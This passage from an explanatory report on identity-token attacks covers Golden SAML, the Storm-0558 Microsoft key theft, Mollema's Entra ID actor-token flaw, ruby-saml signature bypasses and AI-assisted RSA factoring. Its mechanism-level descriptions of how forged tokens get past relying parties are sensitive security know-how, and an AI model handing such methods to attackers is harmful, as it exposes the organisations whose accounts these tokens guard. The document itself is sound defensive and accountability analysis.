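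Parts of this account have independent support. Harris's supervisor at the time confirmed referring him to the response center, and three anonymous colleagues remembered his complaints about the product group's refusal. A New York Police Department official confirmed that Harris had warned the department, which Harris said agreed to turn the feature off. The evidence for the commercial motives is thinner because it rests on Harris's memory of what the manager told him. The managers did not return ProPublica's calls. Microsoft did not dispute or confirm the findings, but said in a statement that it weighs "potential customer disruption, exploitability, and available mitigations".

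Harris left Microsoft for CrowdStrike in August 2020, so he now works for a competitor. He had a personal grievance because CyberArk got the credit for a weakness he had found first. Neither fact explains away his 2019 LinkedIn post, written while he was still at Microsoft, which alluded to the AD FS problem and offered help with it. After the SolarWinds campaign became public, Microsoft advised Microsoft 365 customers to turn off seamless single sign-on, as he had proposed.

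### Smith's testimony

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in 2021 that the attackers had exploited no vulnerability in any Microsoft product or service. In his written Senate testimony, he blamed the theft of keys and credentials from customers' own networks, which was much easier where customers neglected basic precautions. In his written House testimony, *Weathering the Storm* (2021), he added that SAML was an older technology that Microsoft encouraged customers to leave behind but had to keep supporting because many still needed it. In his written answers to the House, *Responses to Questions for the Record from Brad Smith, President, Microsoft Corporation* (2021), he said of safer technology that "we cannot force people to adopt it".

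Senator Marco Rubio asked what Microsoft had done since 2017 about forged credentials. Smith answered by listing five things customers should do, and said any organisation that did all five would in all likelihood have suffered almost no damage (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2022). Only the first deals directly with the AD FS key.

| Smith's advice | Effect on Golden SAML |
|---|---|
| Move the authentication service into the cloud | Removes the AD FS key, if the organisation stops using AD FS altogether |
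| Secure all devices | May stop an intruder before they reach the key |
| Use multi-factor authentication | May stop an intruder earlier, but does not stop a forged assertion |
| Give each person only the access they need | Makes the key harder to reach, but the forger can still impersonate an administrator |
| Run up-to-date antivirus software | May catch the intruder's malware, although the SolarWinds attackers sometimes turned antivirus software off |

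The advice was sound, and Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief then consulting for SolarWinds, partly agreed with it. NDTV reported that Stamos thought customers split between their own servers and Microsoft's cloud were especially at risk and should move entirely to the cloud, but that he also thought Microsoft's cloud identity service was too hard to run securely. But Smith had not answered Rubio's question about what Microsoft had done.

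Two of Microsoft's statements about what it knew are harder to defend. In February 2021 a company lobbyist told Wyden that Golden SAML "had never been used in an actual attack", according to Claims Journal, but the NSA had said publicly two months earlier that attackers had been using it since at least 2017. Smith also wrote to the Senate that people at Microsoft, in government and across the industry had learned of Golden SAML at precisely the same time, from the 2017 article. If Harris's account is right, some Microsoft staff knew earlier. CyberArk also told ProPublica that it had contacted Microsoft staff before publishing.

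ProPublica published Harris's account on 13 June 2024, hours before Smith was due at another House hearing. Representative Seth Magaziner asked whether the earlier testimony had been wrong. Smith had not read the article and, according to Tech Policy Press' *TRANSCRIPT*, complained about its timing. ProPublica replied that it had sent Microsoft detailed questions nearly two weeks earlier. Smith also said the company's new security plans would address the problems Harris had raised, according to Axios' *Microsoft says new protocols address whistleblower concerns* (2024).

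### What Microsoft could have done without calling it a vulnerability

Microsoft is right that Golden SAML is not a coding error, and most of the industry agreed. No patch to AD FS could have stopped relying parties that still trusted a stolen key from accepting tokens signed with it. Harris and Wyden have the stronger argument about what the attack adds to an ordinary intrusion, and about Microsoft's silence. Whether or not it called Golden SAML a vulnerability, the company could have warned customers to protect the AD FS account like a domain administrator's and made the software raise an alarm when someone exported the key.

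It is unclear how much a warning in 2017 would have changed. Customers would have had to act on it, and the SolarWinds attackers used forged assertions against only a small share of their known cloud victims. Turning off seamless single sign-on would not have stopped the attackers from using other stolen credentials.

Microsoft has since classified a closely related problem, the AD FS flaw of July 2026, as a vulnerability. This is consistent with the center's old rule, under which an ordinary user who can get at the key has crossed a boundary but an administrator who copies it has not.

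## How far one signing key reaches: Storm-0558

The SolarWinds attackers had to steal a separate signing key from each organisation whose assertions they wanted to forge. In 2023, Storm-0558 used a single key to forge tokens for mailboxes at 22 organisations. The key belonged to Microsoft, so the victims had not lost it and could not have replaced it.

The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts that examined major cyber incidents, consulted 20 organisations. Microsoft cooperated fully, but much of what the Board reports about Microsoft's systems comes from the company itself, because nobody else had access to them.

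### The limits on a signing key

What a thief can do with a stolen signing key depends on the key's scope, meaning the accounts, services and period for which its tokens are accepted. These limits hold only if relying parties enforce them, by accepting each public key only for the right issuer and dropping it at the right time. The key that Storm-0558 stole worked for more accounts, more services and a longer period than Microsoft intended.

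| Limit | What Microsoft intended | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Personal Microsoft accounts, such as people use for Outlook.com or Xbox | Also work accounts in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service for organisations |
| Services | Those open to personal accounts | Also Exchange Online, and any other service that made the same mistake in checking tokens |
| Time | From 2016 until March 2021 | From 2016 until late June 2023 |

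An attacker with a stolen AD FS key can forge tokens for one organisation's users, at every service that trusts the organisation's identity provider. Microsoft's consumer key reached far more people even within its intended limits, because it could sign a token for any Microsoft consumer. The Board found that the key, combined with the mistake in Exchange Online, gave access to essentially any mailbox on that service anywhere in the world.

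### The intrusion and its toll

Storm-0558 has been active since about 2000. It mainly seeks the mail of diplomats, legislators and economic officials in the United States and Europe, and of people connected with Taiwan or the Uyghurs. Microsoft judged with moderate confidence in *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) that the group was based in China. The Chinese embassy denied involvement, according to The Record's *Microsoft disputes report that Chinese hackers could have accessed suite of programs*. Since August 2024 Microsoft has called the group Antique Typhoon, though most writing about the case keeps the older name.

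The group had an established interest in sign-in systems. Google's analysts linked at least one entity associated with the group to Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. The intruders in that campaign looked for the source code of sign-in systems, the engineers who wrote it, and the places where companies kept their keys.

In 2023 Storm-0558 used the stolen key to forge tokens for the people whose mail it wanted. It presented each token to Outlook Web Access, the browser version of Microsoft's mail service, through an ordinary sign-in route. The service accepted the token and issued its own access token for the mailbox. The group's scripts then downloaded messages, attachments and whole conversations.

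A flaw in the mail service made this easier. One of its interfaces issued access tokens, and it accepted a token it had issued earlier as sufficient grounds for a new one. The group could therefore renew its access without going back to an identity provider or presenting another forged token. Microsoft called this a design flaw and changed the interface to accept only tokens from its identity providers. The flaw was more convenient than necessary for Storm-0558, since anyone with the key could sign another token when the last one expired. But it also meant that a Microsoft system had issued the tokens used to read mail, after accepting a forged one.

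The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Microsoft dated the first access to 15 May 2023, but the Board heard that it may have been earlier, because Microsoft based that date on logs it normally kept for only 30 days. The State Department noticed the intrusion in mid-June and told Microsoft, which had not detected it.

The Board gives these figures for the toll:

- **22 organisations.** They included the US State and Commerce departments and three think tanks. Outside the United States they included four government bodies, four educational institutions and three private organisations.
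- **503 personal accounts.** Their owners were probably associated with the 22 organisations. At least 391 of the accounts were in the United States, and some belonged to former government officials.
- **About 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.** The department found 13 affected accounts, in three batches.

Microsoft's first public estimate, in July 2023, was that about 25 organisations were affected. Other early details also changed. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the group had got in on 21 June, but logs later put the date at 6 June. Microsoft first reported three affected accounts to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and then found more. By mid-July it had notified 63 prominent people in Britain that the group had targeted or compromised them.

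The victims included US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo; Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China; Daniel Kritenbrink, the State Department's senior official for East Asia; and Congressman Don Bacon, a member of the House Taiwan Caucus. The intrusion came just before Secretary of State Antony Blinken's June 2023 trip to Beijing, and the first accounts the State Department identified included those of staff preparing for the trip. The stolen mail was unclassified, according to a CISA statement quoted in CRN's *Microsoft Cloud Breach*, but the Board thought some of the mailboxes probably contained information about American policy towards China.

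The list of victims is short for a key that could open almost any mailbox. Microsoft believed that the group limited itself, weighing what it wanted to collect against the risk of detection. The Board thought the group also put urgent, high-value targets first. If so, the number of victims reflects the group's restraint and is a poor measure of how much harm the key could have done.

### A key seven years old

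Microsoft designed its consumer identity system more than 20 years ago, and engineers changed its signing keys by hand. The company later built a separate system for organisations, now called Entra ID, and automated key changes there. It planned to move the consumer system to the same technology but had not done so by 2023.

Replacing a signing key, known as rotation, is easy to get wrong. Relying parties need the new public key before the identity provider starts signing with the new private key, and they need to keep the old public key until the last tokens signed with the old private key have expired. If either step goes wrong, relying parties reject legitimate users. Microsoft's manual rotation process caused a major cloud outage in 2021, and the company then stopped rotating its consumer keys altogether.

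When Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys by hand after a rotation caused an outage, it had no automated system to tell the responsible teams that a key had grown old, and it did not create one. A pause of a few weeks would have been reasonable, but the 2016 key, due to retire in March 2021, stayed on the list of keys that relying parties accepted. Microsoft also told the Board that unforeseen difficulties in strengthening the consumer key systems had delayed the key's removal. Both explanations can be true, because Microsoft was trying to replace the system it had stopped maintaining by hand.

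Microsoft described the key as "inactive", but that was true only in the sense that its identity system no longer signed tokens with it. Relying parties still accepted tokens signed with the key, so a forger who had it could still use it.

Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz checked the key's dates by comparing archived copies of Microsoft's published lists of public keys (*Compromised Microsoft Key*). One key had been listed since at least 2016 and disappeared between 27 June and 5 July 2023, and its certificate had the same fingerprint as the one Microsoft had published for the stolen key. The certificate was valid from 5 April 2016 to 4 April 2021, so it had expired more than two years before Storm-0558 used the key. The key still worked, evidently because relying parties checked whether it was on the list and ignored the date on its certificate.

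### Why a consumer key opened work mail

An old consumer signing key should still not have worked on State Department accounts, because those accounts belong to Entra ID, which signs with its own keys and keeps them in a different system.

The mistake grew out of a shared endpoint that Microsoft introduced in September 2018, a single web address from which an application could fetch the public keys of both the consumer system and the system for organisations. Customers had asked for this so they could build applications that accepted both kinds of account. An application that uses the shared endpoint has to check each token against the keys of the right system.

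Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how the mail service came to omit the check:

1. Microsoft updated its documentation in 2018 to set out which keys were for which accounts.
2. It did not update the software libraries that it supplied for checking signatures, so the libraries verified the arithmetic and left the key's scope to the developer.
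3. In 2022 the mail systems began to use the shared endpoint.
4. The mail developers assumed that the libraries did all the necessary checking, and added no check of their own.

From then on, Exchange Online would accept a token identifying a government employee even if it was signed with a key for personal accounts. As in the earlier hospital example, one issuer could vouch for another's users, but here both issuers and the relying party belonged to Microsoft. Outside developers who used the shared list had the same instructions and libraries, and Microsoft didn't add the check to its libraries until July 2023.

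Microsoft does not know when Storm-0558 found out that consumer keys could be used to access work accounts. It told the Board that the group had been studying Microsoft's technology in test tenants and may have discovered this by trial and error.

The intrusion into government mail needed both failures. If Microsoft had kept the old key but checked which accounts it was for, Storm-0558 could still have read personal mail, including the 503 accounts, but not the mail of the State or Commerce departments. If Microsoft had retired the key on schedule, it would have stopped working at least nine months before the mail systems began using the shared list, and no mistake in 2022 could have made it valid again.

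The Board makes both points, and the one about personal mail is sound. It is less certain that retiring the key would have prevented the intrusion. Regular rotation shuts out a thief who copied a key once, but a thief who can return to the same place can copy the next key too. Microsoft could not tell the Board how Storm-0558 took the key, so it is unclear whether the group could have taken a replacement.

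### What else the key could open

On 21 July 2023, ten days after Microsoft disclosed the intrusion, Wiz published an analysis arguing that the key could give access to far more than Outlook.com and Exchange Online, the only services Microsoft had named. The researchers worked out which types of application would have trusted the key.

| Type of application | Whether a token forged with the key would work |
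|---|---|
| Accepts personal accounts only | Yes, for any personal account |
| Accepts personal and work accounts | Yes for personal accounts; for work accounts, only if the application did not check which issuer the key was for |
| Accepts work accounts from many tenants | Only if a developer had pointed the application at the shared list by mistake |
| Accepts work accounts from one tenant | No |
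| Uses the older of Microsoft's two token versions | No |

Applications open to personal accounts include the consumer versions of Microsoft services, such as OneDrive, and any outside website with a "login with Microsoft" button. Wiz estimated that millions of applications were potentially vulnerable.

A Microsoft spokesperson first told The Record that many of Wiz's claims were "speculative and not evidence-based". Wiz said it was surprised because Microsoft's security response center had reviewed the post before publication. After the article appeared, Microsoft sent a milder statement calling the findings hypothetical attack scenarios and adding, "we've not observed those outcomes in the wild". Shir Tamari, the Wiz researcher who led the work, said that Microsoft engineers had corrected parts of the analysis and that "eventually they approved everything", according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft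 downplays damaging report on Chinese hacking its own engineers vetted*. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker who was not involved in the research, called it "unimpeachable".

Wiz mostly described what the key could give access to, while Microsoft mostly described what it had seen Storm-0558 access. The Board agreed with Wiz about the key's reach, which means Microsoft's first reply was wrong. It wrote that Storm-0558 could have used the key on other Microsoft applications and on outside ones, whether they trusted it deliberately, because they accepted personal accounts, or by accident, because they checked tokens incorrectly.

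According to a table by Wiz's researchers, applications restricted to one organisation's accounts were safe, and work accounts in other applications were at risk only where a developer had made a mistake. Some coverage gave the impression that the key opened everything. CRN repeated a remark by Ami Luttwak, a founder of Wiz, that such a key gives access to "almost any app – as any user", which goes beyond the table. Wiz named SharePoint and Teams among the affected services, but as applications that accept personal accounts. It did not show that an organisation's files in those services were exposed as its mail was.

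Microsoft's statement that it saw no other use of the key is stronger evidence for its own systems than for outside applications. None of Microsoft's systems still signed with the 2016 key, so any recent token bearing its signature had to be the intruder's, and the company searched both its consumer and its organisational systems for such tokens. Forged tokens sent to outside applications would have gone there directly, so Microsoft would not have seen them. Wiz pointed out that most application owners did not record which key had signed a token, and for those applications nobody had the evidence to say whether Storm-0558 used the key.

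The group's behavior in this campaign offers some reassurance. It read selected people's mail, and Microsoft found no sign that it did anything else once inside. A group that wanted diplomatic correspondence had little reason to sign in to shopping sites. But this argument rests on motive and applies only to Storm-0558, not to anyone with whom the group may have shared the key.

### How Storm-0558 got the key

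Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, ranging from an insider who stole the key when Microsoft created it to an adversary with a quantum computer powerful enough to derive the private key from the public one. For each one, a team tried to prove how the theft had occurred, and to show that it could no longer happen in the same way and that Microsoft would now detect it. The work was still going on nine months after the discovery.

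Microsoft found no sign of an intrusion into its identity system or the system that signs tokens, and it considered an insider unlikely. After Microsoft invalidated the key, it saw the group try and fail to make new tokens with it, then turn to phishing, which suggests that the group had no second working key. The Board still considered it unresolved whether the group had taken other keys or sensitive data.

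#### The acquired company's engineer

Microsoft mainly suspected an earlier break-in. In April 2020 it had completed its purchase of Affirmed Networks, a 5G mobile network company. Microsoft believes Storm-0558 had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's computer because of the engineer's expertise. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer credentials for its corporate network, and the engineer used them on the compromised computer. The group copied a genuine authentication token and replayed it to sign in as the engineer.

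The group was in Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. It read documents in SharePoint, where staff store files, and Microsoft concluded that it was looking for material on identity systems and on how Microsoft manages its cloud. This is the only other intrusion by the group into its network that Microsoft knows of. The material the group sought suggests a link to the key, but Microsoft has no direct evidence of one.

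#### The crash-dump account and its correction

On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published an account that seemed to explain how Storm-0558 had obtained the key. According to Microsoft, the consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and produced a crash dump, a snapshot of the failed program that engineers use to find the fault. Crash dumps should leave out signing keys, but a race condition, a fault whose effect depends on the order in which operations finish, let this key through. Staff believed the dump was harmless and moved it from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, where scans for stray credentials missed the key. Storm-0558 then took over an engineer's account that had access to the debugging environment.

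Microsoft said it had not kept logs long enough to have a record of the theft, but it called this the most probable way the group got the key. It also said that it had finished its technical investigation and had fixed the race condition and the scanning faults. Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update* praised the company's openness but said the explanation raised as many questions as it answered.

Soon after publishing, Microsoft realised that parts of the account were wrong. It corrected them on 12 March 2024, in a note above the original text.

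| September 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|
| A crash dump from April 2021 contained the key. | Microsoft has not found a crash dump that contains the key. |
| The race condition let the key into the dump. | The race condition affected only whether a dump could leave the signing environment. |
| Moving the dump to the debugging environment was consistent with the standard process. | Nothing prohibited the move at the time, so it could have happened. The standard process now forbids it. |
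| Scanning missed the key, and Microsoft had corrected the problem. | Scanning tools have further limitations, which Microsoft will address as it discovers them. |

Without the dump, the explanation describes only what could have happened. Microsoft kept as its "leading hypothesis" a more general version, in which operational errors let key material out of the signing environment and the group reached it through a compromised engineer's account. According to the Board, however, Microsoft had concluded soon after September that the crash dump explanation was no more probable than others, and it found no evidence that anyone had moved the key improperly.

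Microsoft's delay in correcting the post did the company more damage than the error itself. Microsoft told the Board in November 2023 that the post was inaccurate, and that it had not decided whether to issue a new one. When the Board asked again in writing, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would disclose legally privileged information. It also argued that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers had relied on the post to judge their own risk. A company that does not know how it lost a key cannot tell customers whether the gap is still there. Microsoft corrected the post eight days before the date on the Board's report.

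#### What has emerged since

Later documents do not settle how Storm-0558 got the key. In September 2024, TechTarget described the investigation as ongoing. In April 2025, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), a progress report on the company's security programme, described improvements to the protection of signing keys and said they helped against the methods "we suspect the actor used". The summary of the next available report, *Securing our future* (2026), published in July 2026, does not mention the theft. If Microsoft has found the answer, it does not appear to have announced it.

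### The Board's verdict on Microsoft

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and "should never have occurred". It judged Microsoft's security culture inadequate and in need of an overhaul.

It based this on a series of errors, most of them described above: the halt to key rotation, the missing check in the mail service, the compromised computer that Microsoft let onto its network in 2021, and the uncorrected post. It added that Microsoft had not detected the loss of one of its most valuable keys, had learned of it from a customer, and lacked protections that other large cloud companies had. It also cited Midnight Blizzard's separate intrusion into Microsoft, disclosed in January 2024, and said that Microsoft must meet the highest standards because so much depends on its products.

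The Board conceded that any one of the failings might be understandable by itself, and based its case that Microsoft had a bad culture on the pattern. The halt to key rotation is the best evidence for this view because it was deliberate. Microsoft knew that the consumer keys were ageing, had already automated key rotation for organisations, and left the consumer system without either a working process or an alarm for about two years. The missing check in the mail service is weaker evidence, because developers at any company may assume that a library does more than it does, although Microsoft has less excuse because it wrote the library.

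Some of the Board's other grounds deserve less weight. The Board noted the Midnight Blizzard intrusion but did not investigate it. Its information on other cloud companies came largely from meetings with those companies, which compete with Microsoft and were not under investigation for a stolen key at the time. Neither limitation affects the facts about Microsoft, which the company itself supplied.

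The Board recommended that Microsoft's chief executive and directors take charge of the matter, publish a plan with dates, and hold senior managers to it. It suggested that the company consider delaying new cloud features until it had made substantial security improvements. In support, it quoted a 2002 email in which Bill Gates told all staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features. The Board thought Microsoft had drifted from that principle.

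Microsoft announced a reform programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, before the Board reported. By April 2025, according to Microsoft, it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to work on the programme for 11 months and tied a security goal to every employee's performance review. One shared library now checked 90 percent of the tokens that Entra ID issued for Microsoft's own applications, which addresses the kind of mistake that the mail developers made. The company considered five of the programme's 28 objectives nearly complete. Microsoft's figures measure the work done more directly than the culture that the Board criticised.

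## Forgery without the signing key

Storm-0558 needed both a stolen signing key and a faulty check in Microsoft's mail service. In other attacks, the relying party's mistake is enough to make it accept a token that the identity provider never issued, even though the attacker has no signing key.

Two kinds of failure let an attacker forge a token without the signing key. A relying party may verify a genuine signature but then act on text that the signature does not cover, or the signature algorithm may fail, so that anyone can compute valid signatures from public information. Replacing the signing key ends a Golden SAML attack but solves neither of these problems, because the relying party would make the same mistake with the new key, and an attacker who had broken the algorithm could forge signatures for that key too.

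### Actor tokens in Entra ID

In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a way to act as any user, including administrators, in almost any organisation's Entra ID tenant. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) traces the flaw to tokens that Microsoft's services used to communicate with one another.

Exchange Online, for example, sometimes needs to look something up in another Microsoft service for a customer's employee. To do this, it obtained an actor token, signed by Entra ID, that allowed it to act for the users of one tenant. Exchange then put the actor token inside a second, unsigned token that named the employee, and sent that to the other service. For 24 hours, Exchange could write more of these unsigned tokens, for any user, without contacting Entra ID again.

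That arrangement is safe only if outsiders cannot get actor tokens and the receiving service checks that both tokens concern the same tenant. But customers could get actor tokens for their own tenants, and the receiving service did not compare the tenants. That service, the Azure AD Graph API, is an older interface for reading and changing an organisation's directory. It accepted the signed actor token from one tenant and took the user and the tenant from the unsigned part. The tenant claim matched the tenant that owned the data, as the acceptance rule requires, because the attacker had written the claim.

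Mollema discovered this by changing the tenant in a test token while preparing conference talks. The expected response was a rejection, but the interface returned an error indicating that the user did not exist in that tenant. When Mollema supplied the identifier of a user who did exist there, the interface returned data.

An attacker could easily have found the identifiers. Tenant identifiers are public, and Microsoft had numbered users in sequence, so an attacker could have guessed a valid user number in minutes or hours. Directories also stored the user numbers of guests from other organisations, so an attacker with access to one tenant could have entered its guests' home tenants. Mollema estimated that an attacker could have gathered within minutes what was needed to compromise most tenants in the world. This is a projection, since Mollema tried the individual steps only in test tenants.

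Mollema thought the attack probably could not have crossed from the public cloud into Microsoft's separate national clouds, because those sign with their own keys. This was untested too.

### What the victims could have seen

An attacker who impersonated an ordinary user could have read an organisation's user list, groups, roles, security settings and application permissions. By impersonating a Global Administrator, the attacker could also have changed any of these, and so gained access to mail, files and anything the organisation ran in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Conditional Access, the rules Entra ID customers use to restrict sign-ins, did not apply to actor tokens, so even strictly configured tenants were exposed.

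| What the attacker did | What the victim's logs would have shown |
|---|---|
| Obtained an actor token | Nothing. Microsoft did not log these requests, and any log would have been in the attacker's own tenant. |
| Read the directory | Nothing. The old interface gave customers no log of individual requests. |
| Changed a setting or created an account | Usually an audit entry with the impersonated administrator's user name beside the display name of a Microsoft service, such as Exchange. |

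The odd pairing in the last row is a useful clue, and Mollema published a search for it. An administrator who did not know to look for it would probably have mistaken the entry for a colleague's work.

Microsoft fixed the flaw worldwide on 17 July 2025, three days after Mollema reported it. On 6 August it stopped customers from using credentials in their own tenants to get actor tokens for the old interface. On 4 September it published *CVE-2025-55241 Azure Entra Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability*, which told customers that they did not need to do anything because the fault was in Microsoft's own service. Microsoft gave the flaw the highest severity score, 10 out of 10, in the public record that MITRE hosts.

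Microsoft's internal monitoring found no abuse. Outsiders can't check this for the most likely kind of abuse, quietly reading data, because the victims had no logs of it. In 2023 the State Department noticed Storm-0558 before Microsoft did, but no customer could have noticed someone reading its directory through this flaw. CISA's September 2025 note on the public record lists only a proof of concept and links to Mollema's article. The best evidence against widespread abuse is that an attacker who wanted more than directory data would usually have had to change something, which would have left an audit entry.

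Mollema blamed the design of actor tokens more than the missing check, calling it "something that never should have existed". Even with the check, anyone who got hold of an actor token could impersonate every user in one tenant for a day, and nobody could revoke it. Microsoft wrote in July 2025 that it was removing such practices from its systems, but according to Mollema it did not say how many services still relied on them.

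### Signature checks in SAML libraries

SAML relying parties have made a similar mistake, verifying one thing and reading another. Most developers use a library to check assertions, so a flaw in the library affects every service that uses it.

GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* describes two flaws in ruby-saml, a library for programs written in Ruby, that its maintainer fixed in March 2025. To see how they worked, it helps to know how an identity provider signs an assertion in XML:

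1. It computes a hash of the assertion.
2. It writes the hash into a small block of text.
3. It signs the block.
4. It puts the block and the signature inside the assertion.

To verify the assertion, the relying party removes the signature section, hashes what remains, and compares the result with the hash in the block. It also verifies the signature on the block. Both checks must use the same block, because the signature protects the assertion only through that hash.

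Ruby-saml read each XML document with two parsers and mixed their results. An attacker could write a document in which each parser found a different signature section. The library then verified the identity provider's real signature on a real block, but compared the attacker's false assertion with a hash that the attacker had supplied. Both checks passed because the library did not confirm that they used the same signature section.

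The attacker still needed one genuine signature from the target organisation's identity provider. A junior employee could use their own assertion to sign in as the chief executive. In some cases, a signed document that the identity provider published for anyone to download also worked. GitHub found that GitLab, a rival code-hosting service, was exploitable and warned GitLab's security team.

Several features of XML invite this kind of error:

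- The signature is inside the text it protects, so software has to cut it out before checking the rest.
- A document may contain several signatures and assertions, and the software has to search for the right ones.
- The same content can be written in more than one way, with attributes in a different order, for instance. Software therefore converts the text to a standard form before hashing it, and the conversion can go wrong.

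A JSON Web Token is simpler because its signature covers one unbroken string, the header and body. A careless relying party can still accept a forged one, however. The unsigned tokens that Mollema used were JSON Web Tokens.

The March 2025 fixes were incomplete. The maintainer had kept both parsers so that existing programs would keep working. *The Fragile Lock*, by PortSwigger, a company that makes web security testing tools, reports new ways around one of the two patched versions, 1.12.4. The researchers also found a fault in the conversion step. If a well-formed document contained one unusual kind of declaration, the library failed to convert the text and hashed an empty result instead. The hash of empty text is a known constant, which an attacker can write into the block. Some PHP libraries had the same fault, but two other XML signature tools that the researchers examined did not. PortSwigger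 calls a message that exploits the fault a "Golden SAML Response", but the technique needs no stolen key and has little in common with Golden SAML.

GitLab's advisory *CVE-2025-66567* (December 2025) confirms that the fix in 1.12.4 was incomplete and lists the other patched version, 1.18.0, as unaffected.

At least one of these flaws worked outside the laboratory. PortSwigger's researchers used the Ruby flaw to create an account on an unnamed large commercial service and bypass its sign-in. Neither GitHub nor PortSwigger describes an attack by criminals or spies, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because GitHub knew of no reliable sign of an attack. The company could only suggest looking for SAML sign-ins from places where the user was unlikely to be.

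Repair was also slower than in Microsoft's case. GitHub received the first report in November 2024, the fixed library appeared four months later, and every operator then had to install it. Microsoft could repair its own interface for all its customers at once, in three days.

### If the signature algorithm failed

An attacker who could break the signature algorithm would not need a faulty relying party. In RS256, described earlier, the public number *n* is the product of two secret primes, *p* and *q*. Anyone who finds them can almost immediately compute the private key *d*, the number for which *e* × *d* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). Identity providers publish *n*, so the attacker would need only a way to factor it into *p* and *q*.

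The attacker could then forge tokens as freely as if they had stolen the key, and relying parties could no longer trust any token signed with it. There would be no theft to detect, and keeping the key in dedicated hardware would not help. A general break would endanger every identity provider that used the same algorithm with keys of the same length or shorter, while Storm-0558's key endangered Microsoft's customers. Relying parties would have to stop accepting the algorithm, so identity providers would first need another one to sign with.

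Whether this is a real danger depends mostly on key length. The standard that defines RS256 requires *n* to be at least 2,048 bits long. The largest number of this kind publicly factored has 896 bits. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes, which anyone can multiply to confirm the result. Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored the number on 19 September 2026 with the help of Claude, the company's AI model. The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 30 years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). It was the second factoring record in 16 days (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*).

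The gap between 896 and 2,048 bits is much larger than it looks. The best published method for numbers of this size, the number field sieve, takes roughly

exp(1.923 × (ln *n*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *n*)^(2/3))

steps. By this formula a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number about 35 billion times as much. Scaled up from Weis's run, that is around a trillion GPU-years. The formula leaves out smaller terms, so the figures are rough, but no plausible correction brings 2,048 bits within reach of the same method. A 1,024-bit key is another matter, at perhaps 900 GPU-years, and any organisation that still signs assertions with one should replace it.

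An attacker can also try to forge a signature without finding the private key. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, reports a test by Google DeepMind and university cryptographers in which two AI agents forged one 1,024-bit RSA signature in just over three days. They used about a quarter of the computing resources that another group had used in a September experiment. But the method needs about four billion requests to a signing device that will sign any data the attacker chooses, and it does not work if the device hashes each message itself. The test used a software imitation of a signing device. An intruder who could send that many requests to an identity provider's signing device could probably have it sign false tokens directly. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to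 Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure.

### The December 2026 announcement

Such estimates assume that nobody has a better method. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and were not "an immediate threat to the public". Their statement names no algorithm. The companies reported their findings to the US government and are withholding the methods.

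The US government has not named the affected standards either. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'*, nobody has said whether the findings weaken those standards or break them. Johnson read the joint statement as a sign that the companies' AI is not close to completely breaking any form of modern cryptography. It is not publicly known whether the findings weaken RS256 or the elliptic-curve algorithms that some identity providers use for signing instead.

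Rumours made the news harder to follow. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) says that social media claims that RSA had been broken were false. The article appeared on 1 December, before the joint statement, and concerned four papers that Anthropic had just published on newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The joint statement says that the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to those papers and do not affect the newer standards.

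Nothing published so far lets anyone forge a token signed with RS256 and a 2,048-bit key. Anthropic and OpenAI have nevertheless responded to the findings by bringing forward their own move to the newer standards by several years, to the first half of 2027. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which Amazon, Google and Microsoft also signed, urges other organisations to speed up the same change.

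## Valid tokens issued on bad grants: Midnight Blizzard and added identity providers

An attacker who can get an identity provider to issue a genuine token does not need to forge one. The token passes all five tests in the acceptance rule because the attacker has either changed what the system permits or taken over an application that already had permission.

Relying parties depend on a list of grants and a list of trusted identity providers. A bad grant is one that the organisation would not have approved, or would have withdrawn if anyone had remembered it. Midnight Blizzard abused grants inside Microsoft, and other attackers, including a ransomware gang, have added their own identity providers to victims' trusted lists. Replacing the victim's signing key does not remove either kind of intruder, because Entra ID would sign the next token for a bad grant with the new key, and an added identity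 provider signs with its own key.

### Applications that act for a person and applications that act alone

An OAuth application can hold two kinds of permission. With a delegated permission, it acts on behalf of a signed-in user and can do no more than that user could. A calendar program with delegated access to an engineer's mailbox cannot open the director's. With an application permission, the program acts as itself and is not limited by any user's rights. An application permission to read mail can cover every mailbox in the organisation, so only an administrator can consent to it.

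Ordinary users can consent to less, but attackers still seek their consent. *Clicking 'Allow' on a Google and Microsoft permission screens* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the FBI warned in September 2026 about criminals who trick people into granting access on these screens. Multi-factor authentication does not stop this trick, known as consent phishing, because the victims sign in themselves and can pass every check. The attacker's application then receives genuine tokens for the victim's account.

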